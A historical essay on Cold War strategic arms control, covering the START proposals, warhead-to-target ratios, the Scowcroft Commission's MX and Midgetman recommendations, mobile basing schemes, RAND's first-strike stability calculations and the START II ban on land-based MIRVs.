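In May 1982, Reagan presented his plan for the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). The Congressional Research Service (1982) described the plan's main purpose as reducing the weapons that could quickly destroy hardened targets such as silos. According to *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), the first phase would allow each side 5,000 warheads on no more than 850 ballistic missiles, counting land-based and submarine-launched missiles together. No more than 2,500 of the warheads could be on land-based missiles.

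The limit of 850 missiles works against the stated purpose. A country that kept its full 5,000 warheads would have needed an average of nearly six per missile. By Kent's figures for mid-1983, the American average was about 4.5 and the Soviet average about 3.3, so both would have had to put more warheads on each missile, on average. If the United States had kept 2,500 warheads on three-warhead Minuteman IIIs, it would have needed 833 missiles, leaving 17 for all its submarines. Putting those 2,500 warheads on ten-warhead missiles would have taken only 250.

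Critics saw this at once. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* argued that, with existing weapons, deeper cuts would leave fewer targets and make the result of a first strike easier to calculate. The commission asked the administration to reconsider the launcher limit, because cutting launchers "further increases the ratio of warheads to targets". Within the government, every agency favoured radical cuts in warheads, but only the State Department wanted to limit launchers, to 1,500, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*.

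Senator Sam Nunn proposed a "builddown", in which a country would scrap two old missiles for each new one it deployed. Kent told him that this repeated the mistake, since the new missile could be much larger than the two old ones. At Nunn's request, Kent and two colleagues drafted a version that counted each missile by its size or the number of warheads tested on it, whichever gave the higher figure. An SS-18 counted as 20 and a Minuteman III as 3. Reagan endorsed the idea, but the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in protest at new American missiles in Europe. Kent knew of no later agreement that used it.

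By 1988 the American and Soviet governments were discussing a limit of 1,500 warheads on land-based missiles. The defence analyst Jeffrey Record objected that the treaty would cut the targets along with the warheads. In *Without Mobility, START Won't Go*, he noted that 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each would use a third of the American allowance, and predicted that the smaller force would be a far more tempting target.

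The arithmetic only partly supports him. With 50 MX missiles, all 450 single-warhead Minuteman IIs and 183 Minuteman IIIs, the United States would have had 683 silos facing 1,500 Soviet warheads, a ratio of 2.2, less than half the 1983 figure. Soviet planners could still have aimed two warheads at every silo, but they would have kept about 130 in reserve, compared with 2,900 in 1983. The ratio would also have depended on which missiles the United States scrapped. If it had kept three-warhead Minutemen instead of the single-warhead ones, the ratio would have been 3.9.

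According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the analysts Edward Warner and David Ochmanek were less worried because they thought American silos were already vulnerable and Soviet planners would not use more than three warheads on each. Their argument is a good reply to concern about the ratio rising from 5 to 10, but it doesn't apply to a choice between ratios of 3 and 1.

### RAND's calculation of 1988

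Kent later tested whether smaller forces would be safer when submarines and bombers were included. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) compares how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and perhaps was struck first, for several possible American and Soviet forces.

Their main tool was the drawdown curve, which shows how many weapons each side has left after each step of an attack by one side on the other's nuclear forces. The attacker starts with the targets where each warhead destroys the most, which are missile submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and then moves on to ICBMs in silos. It ends with the areas where bombers might be flying or submarines patrolling, which take many warheads for little result. The analysts drew a second curve for an attack by the other side. If either attacker could reduce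 its victim to very few weapons, they judged the position unstable.

The calculation varied the types, numbers and readiness of weapons. It left out everything else that might matter in a crisis, such as stress, false information and mistakes about the enemy's intentions. Kent used the term *first-strike stability* for the part of crisis stability that depends only on those three factors.

In a 1989 sequel, Kent and Thaler turned the surviving weapons into costs, much as Canavan later did. Damage that a government failed to inflict counted 0.3 times as much as damage it suffered. For each side, they divided the cost of striking first by the cost of striking second, then multiplied the two ratios to get their index. If each side's cost were 0.6 when it struck first and 0.8 when it struck second, the index would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

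Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the forces of 1988. They also found that just reducing those forces would do little for stability and might make it worse, because the types of weapons and how each side based them mattered more than the total. For example, if a hypothetical country has 30 missile submarines and keeps half of them at sea, an attacker cannot find 15. If a treaty cuts the fleet to 20, only ten are safe unless the navy keeps a larger share at sea. Kent's RAND memoir adds that banning mobile land-based missiles would do similar harm, and that some cheating could help stability because an attacker cannot aim at hidden missiles.

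The study supports the case against cutting launchers for its own sake. It also weakens the alarm about silos, because Kent considered the forces stable overall even though the Soviets had about five warheads for each American silo. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, again judged first-strike stability to be robust. These results depend on the submarines at sea and the alert bombers surviving, and on leaders comparing costs roughly in line with the formula.

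### More places to hit

The ratio also falls if the defender adds aim points. Having too few aim points was a problem even before anyone had MIRVs. In 1954, the United States and the Soviet Union kept their bombers at only a few bases. Glasser (1986), in *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990*, cites a study from that year in which Albert Wohlstetter calculated that a Soviet first strike could destroy 85 percent of American strategic bombers.

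In 1979, President Carter approved a plan to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Crews would secretly move each missile among its own 23 shelters. An attacker who did not know which shelters were empty would have to aim at all of them. Adding the shelters to the 1,047 existing launchers would have reduced the Soviet warhead-to-target ratio from 4.8 to about 0.9.

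The shelters would also have changed the exchange ratio. With p = 0.8 and one warhead per shelter, the Soviet Union would have used 4,600 warheads to destroy 1,600, a ratio of 0.35. If the same missiles had been in 200 ordinary silos, it could have destroyed as many with only 200. The scheme made a ten-warhead missile as unattractive a target as several single-warhead ones, as long as the missiles' locations stayed secret. If Soviet intelligence had learned to tell full shelters from empty ones, the Soviet Union would again have had to target only 200 sites.

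The shelters would have cost more than $30 billion at the prices of the time and needed a very large area of land. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces thought they would meet the need for long-term survival "reasonably well", but noted significant local opposition. It also recognized that the Soviet Union could respond with more warheads, especially if the SALT II limit of ten per missile lapsed. Ten more on each SS-18 would have added 3,080 warheads, and it was not clear that a new shelter would cost less than a new warhead.

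Reagan cancelled the scheme in October 1981, as he had promised during his election campaign. His administration then proposed putting 100 missiles in 100 new silos close together, so that fratricide among incoming warheads would protect them. That plan, which the commission priced at $22.9 billion over five years, would have added hardly any aim points. The commission instead recommended putting the MX in existing silos while the United States developed a small single-warhead missile. Using existing silos would leave the Soviet warhead-to-target ratio unchanged, but an attacker who destroyed a silo would destroy ten warheads instead of three.

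For mobile missiles, land does the work of silos. An attacker who cannot locate them has to bombard the whole area where they might be. In the early 1960s, Kent examined a proposal to confine each side's mobile missiles to 2,500 square kilometres. He assumed that one warhead would destroy any missile within 3.5 square kilometres, so the area was worth about 714 aim points. If each side had N single-warhead missiles and one side fired all of them, the number of survivors on the other side would be

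N × e^(−N/714)

The number of surviving missiles peaks at about 263, when N is 714. Kent wanted each side to be sure of keeping 300. In an area of that size, the two sides could never both meet that goal, however many missiles they built, because each new missile also added a warhead that could attack the other side. In 3,000 square kilometres, the maximum rises to about 315, and both sides could meet the goal with roughly 600 to 1,200 missiles each.

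### Accuracy, submarines and other targets

Better guidance makes silos easier to destroy without changing the warhead-to-target ratio. In 1983, the commission expected submarine missiles to become accurate enough during the 1990s to threaten silos. The attacker's side of the ratio would then have to include thousands of warheads that the 1983 figures leave out.

The ratio also leaves out weapons that an attacker cannot find. In 1983 the United States had about 5,000 warheads on 34 missile submarines, nearly 150 per submarine. If the Soviet Union could have tracked the submarines at sea, they would have been far better targets than silos. The commission worried about this and recommended research on smaller submarines with fewer missiles. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, Chrzanowski (1991), of the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, expected the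 same worry to grow if later treaties left the United States with only several thousand warheads. Submarines rely on concealment rather than numbers, so a breakthrough in detection could quickly make them vulnerable.

A country at war would also aim at targets other than silos. Chrzanowski used a list of more than 6,000 Soviet targets, of which silos and their launch control centres made up about 1,500. The rest were other military sites, government and command posts, arms factories and energy plants. Warheads reserved for these can't be used against silos, so dividing all of a country's ICBM warheads by the number of enemy silos overstates how many it would probably use per silo.

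Some of those other targets may matter more than any silo. Chrzanowski discussed using better sensors and rapid retargeting to get more out of a smaller arsenal. He warned that if a retaliatory force came to depend on a few such systems, those systems could themselves invite a first strike. An attacker who could disable them might not need a warhead for every silo.

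## Target value and the single-warhead small missile

The target value of an aim point, such as a missile silo, is the striking power its owner loses if it is destroyed. An attacker who destroys a silo removes ten warheads if the missile inside carries ten, but only one if it is a single-warhead missile. In April 1983, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces, usually called the Scowcroft Commission, proposed that the United States lower this value and persuade the Soviet Union to do the same.

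The commission thought Washington had spent years on the wrong problem. Officials had been looking for one large, accurate missile, in one kind of base, that could survive an attack without any help from bombers or submarines. Minuteman had come close to this in the 1960s and for much of the 1970s, when Soviet missiles were too inaccurate to threaten its silos. By 1983 the Soviet Union had thousands of accurate warheads, and the commission considered the old goal practically unattainable. It separated the immediate needs of the force from the long-term ones and made three recommendations:

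1. Start designing a single-warhead missile of about 15 tons, for deployment in the early 1990s.
2. Put 100 ten-warhead MX missiles, of nearly 100 tons each, into existing Minuteman silos.
3. Seek treaties that limit warheads of roughly equal yield instead of launchers.

The members all agreed that none of the three would work alone. The small missile depended on the third, because a treaty that counted launchers would count a small missile the same as an SS-18 with ten warheads.

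When each missile carries only one warhead, an attacking warhead can destroy at most one, as the exchange-ratio formula showed. But the commission added that the missile had to be "suitably based", because the Soviet Union had enough ICBM warheads to destroy nearly all of 500 such missiles in ordinary silos, even at a poor exchange ratio. The commission therefore wanted a missile light enough to travel by road. It preferred to base the missile in several ways at once, because attacking silos requires large or accurate warheads, while attacking vehicles requires bombarding whole areas.

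Spreading the same number of warheads over more missiles would cost more to operate. The commission accepted this, and hoped that lower totals on both sides would eventually reduce the cost. It thought making forces less vulnerable was more important than cutting warheads quickly.

### The MX bargain

The second recommendation seems to contradict the first. The 100 silos held three-warhead Minuteman IIIs, so the MX would more than triple each silo's value as a target. The commission's own glossary describes stability partly as not feeling "compelled to launch" weapons to avoid losing them, and an MX in a silo fits that description poorly.

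The commission gave several reasons for accepting it. It believed the Soviet Union would not negotiate away its large missiles if the United States gave up the only new ICBM it could deploy that decade, and it noted that the 1972 treaty on missile defences had followed an American decision to build some. Four presidents had stressed the need for the MX, and the government had spent over $5 billion on it, so cancelling it would suggest a lack of will. The United States also could not promptly destroy most Soviet silos and bunkers, and the commission thought this weakened the American promise to defend allies. Finally, the existing ICBMs were getting old.

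On vulnerability, the commission relied on the timing problem that Bunn and Tsipis described, in which explosions at the bomber bases would leave the United States time to fire its ICBMs. The commission called firing at that point launch *after* attack. A false alarm would be much less likely than if a president had to rely on radar. But he would still have to decide within minutes or risk losing the missiles, and a survivable force is supposed to spare him that choice.

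Miller (1983), in *Leaning on Scowcroft*, calls the report a clever political package and a recipe for acquiring the MX. In December 1982 the House of Representatives had voted 245 to 176 against funding MX production, so Reagan needed about 30 members to change their votes. The commission offered MX supporters the missile at once, and offered opponents a small missile in ten years and arms control at some unspecified time. Miller warned that opponents might get neither, since the Pentagon had little enthusiasm for the small missile.

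Miller also answered the military arguments. A hundred MX missiles would hardly balance more than 600 large Soviet ones, and earlier talks had produced agreements despite unequal forces. The plan would scrap the relatively new Minuteman IIIs and keep the older Minuteman IIs, which made little sense as modernization. And the Trident II, a submarine missile due in the late 1980s, could destroy the same hardened targets without being a vulnerable target itself. This last point is hard to answer. The commission also supported the Trident II, but it preferred ICBMs for quick, limited strikes because communicating with submarines was harder. That is a reason to have some accurate ICBMs, but it only weakly supports putting ten warheads in each silo.

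Criticism also came from the right. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) praised the small missile but called its timetable too slow, since the first American ICBM had taken only four years from approval to deployment. It defended the MX in silos as a stopgap because every missile that survived an attack would have ten warheads to fire. This is true, but the United States would also lose ten warheads with every MX destroyed.

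The commission said that 100 MX missiles would not threaten stability, because their 1,000 warheads could not cover all of the nearly 1,400 Soviet ICBM silos. By its own reasoning about target value, it should have counted the warheads in the silos rather than the silos themselves. The 638 silos with SS-18s and SS-19s held about 5,060 warheads. If the United States aimed one MX warhead at each of these silos, with a kill probability of 0.8, it would destroy about 4,050 Soviet warheads and have 362 MX warheads left. The real figure might have been much lower, for the reasons Bunn and Tsipis gave about Soviet attacks, but a Soviet planner still had good reason to worry about the MX.

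The bargaining argument is harder to judge. A later treaty banned multiple-warhead land-based missiles, including both the MX and the SS-18, which was the kind of trade the commission had hoped for. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the treaty is poor evidence that the MX worked as a bargaining chip.

### Build-down: a penalty on new warheads

The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the commission's report reproduces Reagan's endorsement of 19 April 1983. He wanted to produce and deploy the MX immediately, and said the small missile could be ready in the early 1990s "if strategic and technical considerations warrant".

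Ten days later, senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy wrote to Reagan supporting the report but asking for firmer commitments. They wanted a new American position in the START talks and an immediate start on the small missile, with high priority even if the defence budget tightened. They also proposed a "build-down" in which each country would eliminate two warheads for every new one it deployed. Because it counted warheads, this version avoided the fault that Kent had found in scrapping two missiles for each new one. But it still treated a new warhead on an MX the same as one on a small missile.

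The senators tried to correct this in a letter to Scowcroft on 9 September (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1983). The new rules would favour small single-warhead missiles and penalise new MIRVed ICBMs, for example by requiring a country to destroy three warheads for each new one deployed on a MIRVed ICBM. Each side would reduce its ballistic missile warheads from 8,000–9,000 to about 5,000. If a fixed annual percentage cut was larger than the cut required by new deployments, the percentage would apply instead, so a country could not avoid reductions by deploying nothing new. The senators called the plan a "double build-down" because a second limit would roughly halve the total destructive capacity of missiles and bombers.

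At three for one, deploying 100 MX missiles would have required the United States to destroy 3,000 warheads, more than it had on all its ICBMs. The commission's plan removed only 354, by retiring the 54 old single-warhead Titans and replacing 100 Minuteman IIIs. The senators were supporting the commission's package while proposing a rule that would have made its main missile much harder to deploy.

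The rule would also have affected the two countries unequally. The Soviet Union had already deployed its SS-18s and SS-19s, so it would face the penalty only when it replaced them. The United States was about to deploy its equivalent. A penalty on new missiles slows the next generation, but reducing the existing one also requires something like the senators' annual percentage reduction.

The senators credited Albert Gore, then a congressman, with arguing for small single-warhead missiles before the commission existed.

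### How the small missile was meant to survive

The missile was soon nicknamed Midgetman. According to the GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (1986), a report by the congressional audit office, the Pentagon wanted more range and flexibility and was studying a version that weighed 37,000 pounds. This was nearly a quarter more than the commission's 15 tons.

*About the Need for the Mobile, Small ICBM in the 1990s* (Collins, 1988) describes how the small missile's mobile launcher would work. Collins, an air force officer, had been responsible for developing the launcher. A diesel tractor of about 1,200 horsepower would pull a trailer carrying the missile, on or off the road. When an attack was close, the crew would retract the trailer's wheels and lower it until it sealed against the ground. Its low, triangular shape would help keep the blast wind from lifting it or rolling it over.

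The air force considered two ways of using these vehicles. They could move at random around large military ranges such as White Sands in New Mexico, which would hide them even without warning of an attack but require more money and people. Or they could wait beside Minuteman silos, one or two at each, and drive away once an attack was under way. The air force chose the second plan, which was cheaper, and expected to deploy up to 500 missiles, starting in 1992.

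Collins estimated how many warheads an attacker would need to bombard the whole area the vehicles might have reached after warning of an ICBM attack, which he took to be 22,000 square miles (about 57,000 square kilometres). He assumed Soviet warheads of 500 kilotons and a launcher able to withstand between 30 and 50 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. The exact design strength was secret. His totals imply that each warhead would destroy a launcher at the weaker end of that range within about 1,450 metres, an area of about 6.59 square kilometres, and one at the stronger end within about 1,040 metres, an area of about 3.37 square kilometres.

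To destroy 90 percent of evenly spread launchers, the attacker must cover 90 percent of the area, or about 51,300 square kilometres. If nine out of ten warheads work, the number needed is:

- weaker launcher: 51,300 / (6.59 × 0.9) ≈ 8,700
- stronger launcher: 51,300 / (3.37 × 0.9) ≈ 16,900

Collins estimated that in 1987 the Soviet Union had about 8,300 ballistic missile warheads ready to fire. Even against the weaker launcher, firing all of them would not have destroyed the 450 warheads those launchers carried. The exchange ratio, or warheads destroyed per warhead used, would have been between about 0.03 and 0.05. The attack would actually have required more warheads than Collins calculated, because he ignored the overlap needed to close the gaps between the circles that each warhead would destroy.

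The estimate depends on the crews getting away in time. Submarine missiles would arrive sooner, so Collins reduced the area to 10,000 square miles for that case. Covering it would still take 4,000 to 8,000 warheads, more than Soviet submarines had ready. But the attacker could use submarine missiles to keep the vehicles from spreading out, then send ICBMs to destroy them. Collins dismissed this threat because American leaders would have clear proof of an attack and could retaliate before the second wave arrived. He may have been right, but his answer requires leaders to make a hurried decision to retaliate, which a survivable missile was supposed to make unnecessary.

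A failure to move at all would have been worse, because one Soviet warhead could destroy two vehicles parked beside a silo, and perhaps the Minuteman inside it too. Until the vehicles moved, the cheaper plan could not guarantee that each attacking warhead would destroy at most one missile.

Future Soviet forces were also uncertain. Dombey (1986), in *Forgoing SALT*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, estimated that close to half of 500 small missiles would survive if both countries kept to limits like those of SALT II. If the Soviet Union instead expanded to about 21,000 warheads, fewer than 15 percent might survive in 1996. The cheapest remedy she found was a larger dispersal area. Both estimates are worst cases, because they apply only if Soviet leaders used thousands of warheads on the small missiles, which would leave many fewer for anything else.

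### How much one warhead per missile mattered

Collins also noticed that for missiles hidden in an area, the exchange ratio depends on the number of warheads per square kilometre, and the number on each vehicle does not matter by itself. This complicates the commission's case. Five hundred warheads across 57,000 square kilometres average one per 114 square kilometres, whether 500 vehicles carry them or 50. In either case, a barrage warhead that clears 6.59 square kilometres and works nine times in ten will destroy about 0.05 warheads on average.

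The single warhead still had advantages. If an attacker found one vehicle, or hit it by luck, the owner would lose one warhead instead of ten. A missile defence would have to stop 500 rising rockets instead of 50. But the main advantage was probably the missile's lower weight. A missile as heavy as the MX could not travel across country in an armoured trailer, so it could not cover nearly as much ground in half an hour.

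The GAO reported that the Pentagon was studying a compromise, mobile missiles of up to 75,000 pounds with two or three warheads. These would have needed fewer vehicles and crews. By Collins's reasoning, they would have been equally poor targets if they could spread their warheads as thinly in the same time, but that would have been harder with larger missiles.

### The contest with the MX on rails

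By 1986 Congress had limited the MX in silos to 50 missiles and linked the MX schedule to the small missile. The air force proposed to put another 50 on trains, and this plan became the small missile's main rival. *The ICBM Problem Rolls On* (Dudney, 1989) describes a later version with two missiles on each of 25 trains. The trains would stay on air force bases in peacetime and disperse over 120,000 miles of American track in a crisis.

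The table compares 50 MX missiles on trains with 500 small missiles. The costs are Collins's figures for fifteen years, in 1988 dollars. The numbers of surviving warheads available for retaliation come from Dombey (1987), in *Modernizing U.S. Strategic Offensive Forces*. "Early warning" means the forces have dispersed before the attack, and "late warning" means about half an hour's notice.

| | 500 small missiles | 50 MX missiles on trains |
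|---|---|---|
| Cost | $46.1 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Cost per deployed warhead | $92 million | $24 million |
| Surviving warheads, early warning | 405 | 405 |
| Cost per survivor, early warning | $114 million | $29 million |
| Surviving warheads, late warning | 243 | 20 |
| Cost per survivor, late warning | $190 million | $595 million |

The trains cost about a quarter as much per surviving warhead as the small missile if they had time to leave, and about three times as much if they didn't. They needed roughly six hours to spread out as effectively as the small missile could in 30 minutes. The choice therefore depended on whether a president would receive several hours of warning and act on it.

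Collins thought that fear of nuclear war would make leaders more careful about warnings than Stalin had been before the German invasion of 1941. He may be right, but a careful president might also hesitate to send 500 warheads out of their bases during a crisis, in case Moscow took it as preparation for an attack. If the trains stayed there, 20 to 40 large Soviet missiles could destroy them all. Although he had worked on the small missile's launcher, Collins still concluded that the trains could do most of that missile's job for much less money. He wanted to develop the small missile more slowly, as insurance against deeper arms cuts and a future threat to submarines.

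Dombey's life-cycle costs exclude money already appropriated, so they leave out what the United States had paid to develop the MX. Excluding that money was the right way to decide what to buy next, but it somewhat exaggerates how much more a single-warhead missile must cost. Even so, the small missile needed ten times as many rockets, guidance systems and launchers to carry the same number of warheads, and each launcher needed a crew. Dudney gives annual operating costs of $500 million for the small missile and $200 million for the MX.

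Mobile missiles also had to be acceptable to the public. The Scowcroft Commission warned that unprotected vehicles would have to spread widely across the country in peacetime. A hardened vehicle could stay on military land until an attack began, which was one reason for developing it. The trains would also remain on bases, but Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, thought the Pentagon had paid too little attention to protesters and saboteurs. The civilian workers who would direct the trains might also reveal where the missiles were.

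Mobile missiles were also harder to verify, because satellites can count silos more easily than moving vehicles. Record, who supported Midgetman, complained that the Reagan administration wanted to ban all mobile missiles while asking for money to put the MX on trains. Collins argued that cheating with small missiles would bring little benefit. By his estimate, a country would need more than 550 additional small missiles to threaten 2,000 hardened targets, but only 55 additional MXs. Hiding 550 launchers would be much harder. His argument applies to cheating in preparation for a first strike, the kind that matters most for crisis stability.

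### Cancellation

The small missile lost support as it became more expensive. The GAO estimated the life-cycle cost of 500 missiles at between $44.8 billion and $52.1 billion. Air Force Magazine's *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* reports that the Senate came close to cancelling the programme at the end of 1987. In February 1988 the administration asked for only $200 million for the following year, though earlier plans had called for about $2.2 billion.

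President George H. W. Bush tried to save both missiles in 1989 because neither had enough votes alone. He proposed to move the 50 MXs already in silos onto trains, give up the second 50, and deploy Midgetman later. The first small missiles would now arrive in 1997. The Senate agreed, but the House cut the money for the trains and voted nothing for Midgetman. Ron Dellums, a Democratic congressman, objected that the United States already had survivable mobile missiles on its submarines. This was a serious objection to spending so much on a second survivable force, but it didn't address the fact that the MXs in silos were still tempting targets. Aspin said that engineers had never had trouble finding technical solutions to ICBM vulnerability, and that the difficulty was finding one that enough members of Congress would accept.

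Midgetman's first flight test, in May 1989, failed, and a second succeeded in April 1991. The Cold War was ending by then, and Bush stopped work on the trains and the mobile launcher in September 1991 and cancelled the small missile in January 1992. The 1983 bargain had produced 50 MX missiles in silos and no Midgetman, much as Miller had feared.

### The Soviet missile that was built

The Soviet Union did deploy a road-mobile, single-warhead ICBM, the Topol, which NATO called the SS-25, in 1985. It weighed about 45 tonnes, well over twice as much as Midgetman, but the large wheeled vehicle that carried it could leave its base and hide.

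American plans suggest that the Topol achieved much of what the commission wanted from a mobile missile. When Collins calculated how many warheads the United States needed, he assumed that the country would not use ballistic missiles against Soviet mobile missiles. According to Dombey's 1987 study, the Reagan administration wanted bombers to find and destroy them instead. A bomber takes hours to arrive, so it is a poor weapon for a surprise attack.

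But the Topol did not replace the large Soviet missiles. In the estimates Collins used for 1996, the Soviet Union would have 441 mobile Topols with one warhead each, or 4 percent of its roughly 11,000 ICBM warheads. It would also have 460 SS-24s, a newer missile with ten warheads, and 360 of those would be in silos. The commission had hoped that single-warhead missiles would gradually replace multiple-warhead ones, but the Soviet Union was building both.

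## The START II ban on multiple-warhead land-based missiles

In his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992, President Bush cancelled the small missile and proposed another way to get rid of MIRVed ICBMs. According to *START II*, a treaty history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, he offered to take two of the three warheads off each Minuteman III if both countries eliminated every land-based missile with several warheads. The United States would then have a single-warhead missile without building a new one.

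Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, replied the next day. He wanted a lower ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads and, reportedly, a wider ban that would cover submarine missiles too. The two presidents settled the outline in June and signed the second Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START II, in Moscow on 3 January 1993. It was the only treaty between the two countries that banned MIRVs on ICBMs, but it never took effect.

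### What the treaty required

START II built on START I, which Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had signed in July 1991. START I cut the SS-18 force from 308 missiles to 154 but let both countries keep MIRVed ICBMs. START II would have removed them in two stages. Under the text in NTI's *START II Treaty*, the first stage limited each country to 4,250 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, with no more than 1,200 on MIRVed ICBMs and 650 on heavy ICBMs, a class that contained only the SS-18. The second stage required the total to fall to 3,500 by 1 January 2003, with at most 1,750 on SLBMs and none on MIRVed ICBMs.

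Only the upper figure in the treaty's final ceiling, usually given as 3,000 to 3,500 warheads, had legal force. The official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), describes 3,000 as the bottom of the range the two governments expected to deploy.

| Missile | Warheads on each | Treatment under START II |
|---|---|---|
| MX (US) | 10 | Destroy or convert the launchers |
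| Minuteman III (US) | 3 | Keep, with one warhead |
| Trident (US, on submarines) | 8 | Keep; Washington expected to leave four on each |
| SS-18 (Russia) | 10 | Destroy the missiles; convert up to 90 silos and destroy the rest |
| SS-24 (Russia) | 10 | Destroy or convert the launchers |
| SS-19 (Russia) | 6 | Keep 105, with one warhead; destroy or convert the launchers of the other 65 |

The rules were strictest for the SS-18. Russia had to destroy every missile and its launch canister, or use the missile up as a space rocket. Russian officials worried about the cost of moving to single-warhead missiles, so the treaty let them reuse 90 of the silos. Workers would pour five metres of concrete into the bottom of each silo and fit a ring no more than 2.9 metres wide near the top, leaving the silo too short and too narrow for an SS-18. American inspectors could check these changes, which, according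 to the commentary, would be extremely difficult and slow to reverse. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, promised in a separate letter to put only single-warhead Topol-type missiles in these silos.

START II also banned both countries from producing, flight-testing or acquiring MIRVed ICBMs, starting in 2003. START I did not ban acquiring them, and the American negotiators thought this gap mattered because Ukraine had inherited advanced missile factories.

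### Downloading, and why it makes the other side nervous

Downloading a missile means removing some of its warheads and counting it as carrying fewer. START assigned each type of missile an agreed number of warheads. Each side's total was calculated by multiplying that number by the number of missiles of that type deployed, then adding the results for all types. A Minuteman III therefore counted as three warheads, even if it carried only one, until the United States formally downloaded every missile at its base.

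START I restricted downloading, or removing warheads from missiles. A country could remove no more than four warheads from any one missile and no more than 1,250 in total. If it removed more than two from each missile of a given type, it had to destroy the platforms that held the warheads and fit new ones. START II kept the limit of four per missile but let Russia remove five from each of 105 SS-19s. It dropped the overall limit, and it also dropped the rule about platforms to save money. A Minuteman III with one warhead could therefore keep the platform built for three.

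START II prohibited uploading, which means putting warheads back on a missile, and flight tests with more than the permitted number of warheads. These rules would restrain a government only if it intended to keep the treaty, whereas the concrete in the SS-18 silos would restrain it either way.

An example shows why this matters for crisis stability. Suppose A and B each have 500 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its target. If A fires everything, it destroys about 400 of B's missiles, leaving B with 100 and itself with none. If A first adds two warheads to each missile, making three, it can aim two warheads at every silo by firing 334 missiles. B is then left with about 20 missiles, while A has 166, carrying 498 warheads.

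Uploading would also make A's silos better targets, because B would destroy 2.4 warheads for each one it used against them, up from 0.8. If B noticed that A had begun uploading during a crisis, it would have a reason to attack before A finished, and A would have a reason to fear this. If either side can quickly undo a ban, the first-strike incentive may therefore return during a crisis, when it is most dangerous.

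The United States would also have been able to restore more warheads than Russia. Restoring four warheads to each of 432 Trident missiles would have added 1,728 to the American total, and restoring two to each of about 500 Minuteman IIIs would have added about 1,000 more. Russia could have restored 525 to its SS-19s, plus any it had taken off submarine missiles. These figures support a complaint repeated in an April 1998 report by analysts working for the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, that the United States had obtained the right to go on "reducing without destroying".

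### Why submarines could keep several warheads

In his letter sending the treaty to the Senate, Bush called MIRVed ICBMs the most destabilizing type of nuclear weapon and described the American submarine force as stabilizing. The distinction is reasonable because the Soviet Union could not find American submarines at sea.

A limit of one warhead per missile would also help less with submarines than with silos, because an attacker would target the whole submarine, which in the American case carried 24 missiles. Sinking one submarine would destroy 96 warheads if each missile carried four, and still 24 if each carried one. To carry 1,750 warheads at sea on single-warhead missiles, the United States would have needed 73 submarines of that size instead of 18.

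But the argument about hiding doesn't apply to submarines in port. A single warhead on a naval base could destroy 96 others, far more than it could by hitting an MX silo. A country with most of its submarines in port would have the same reason to launch quickly as one with MIRVed missiles in silos. Russia was short of money to keep its fleet at sea, so it had more cause to worry about this than the United States.

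The exemption also covered the newer Trident II, a submarine missile accurate enough to destroy Russian silos. START II would have let Russia keep 105 SS-19 silos and 90 converted SS-18 silos, and 1,728 Trident warheads would have been nearly nine per silo. The real number would have been lower, since Russia could put missiles in other silos, some American submarines carried the less accurate Trident I, and others would have been under repair. Even so, limiting ICBMs to one warhead each would have left the United States with far more submarine warheads than it needed to attack those silos.

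The exemption for submarine-launched missiles suited Washington because a ban only on land-based MIRVs affected the main part of Moscow's arsenal but a smaller part of its own. According to figures in *Negotiating Primacy*, the United States estimated in 1980 that the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 percent on SLBMs, while the American shares were 24 and 50 percent. The United States would have given up about 1,500 warheads on the MX and Minuteman III. Russia would have lost about 2,450 from the 154 SS-18s that START I allowed and its 170 SS-19s, not counting its SS-24s.

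Still, the United States accepted a real restriction at sea. Eighteen submarines with eight warheads on each missile would have carried 3,456 warheads, and the ceiling of 1,750 required it to remove about half. A purely self-serving treaty would be unlikely to include such a limit. The exemption seems principled for submarines on patrol, but the American negotiators made no comparable effort to limit accurate submarine missiles, which could threaten silos.

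### Was stability the reason, or the justification?

In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the historian James Cameron argues that American officials used the language of strategic stability to shift the nuclear balance in their favour. His evidence comes from American and Soviet records and is mainly about START I. He treats START II briefly, as a further step in the same direction.

Reagan first proposed the talks in November 1981 without mentioning stability. His administration adopted the term the following spring, as campaigns against nuclear weapons grew in the United States and Europe, and applied it mainly to Soviet weapons. It described large Soviet ICBMs as destabilizing because they could destroy silos, and its own Trident II missile as stabilizing because submarines were hard to find. When the talks turned to limits on different kinds of warhead, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of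 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure." A Soviet general complained that Washington's new concept of stability was only about Soviet heavy missiles.

The dispute over mobile missiles is particularly hard to reconcile with the American account. Washington at first proposed to ban them, saying that limits on them would be too hard to verify. Its officials acknowledged in private that mobile missiles might be much more survivable than fixed ones, and that the United States had no effective way to target them. By Schelling and Halperin's reasoning, that was an argument for allowing them. The Soviet Union eventually got mobile missiles allowed, but START I limited their movements in peacetime.

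The final terms of START I favoured the United States in other ways. The treaty set no new limits on missile defence. It counted a B-52 bomber that could carry 20 long-range cruise missiles as carrying ten. Cruise missiles on ships and submarines stayed outside its main limits, with only an unverified promise to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones. Both countries had a nominal ceiling of 6,000 warheads, but according to an internal Soviet analysis, the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400.

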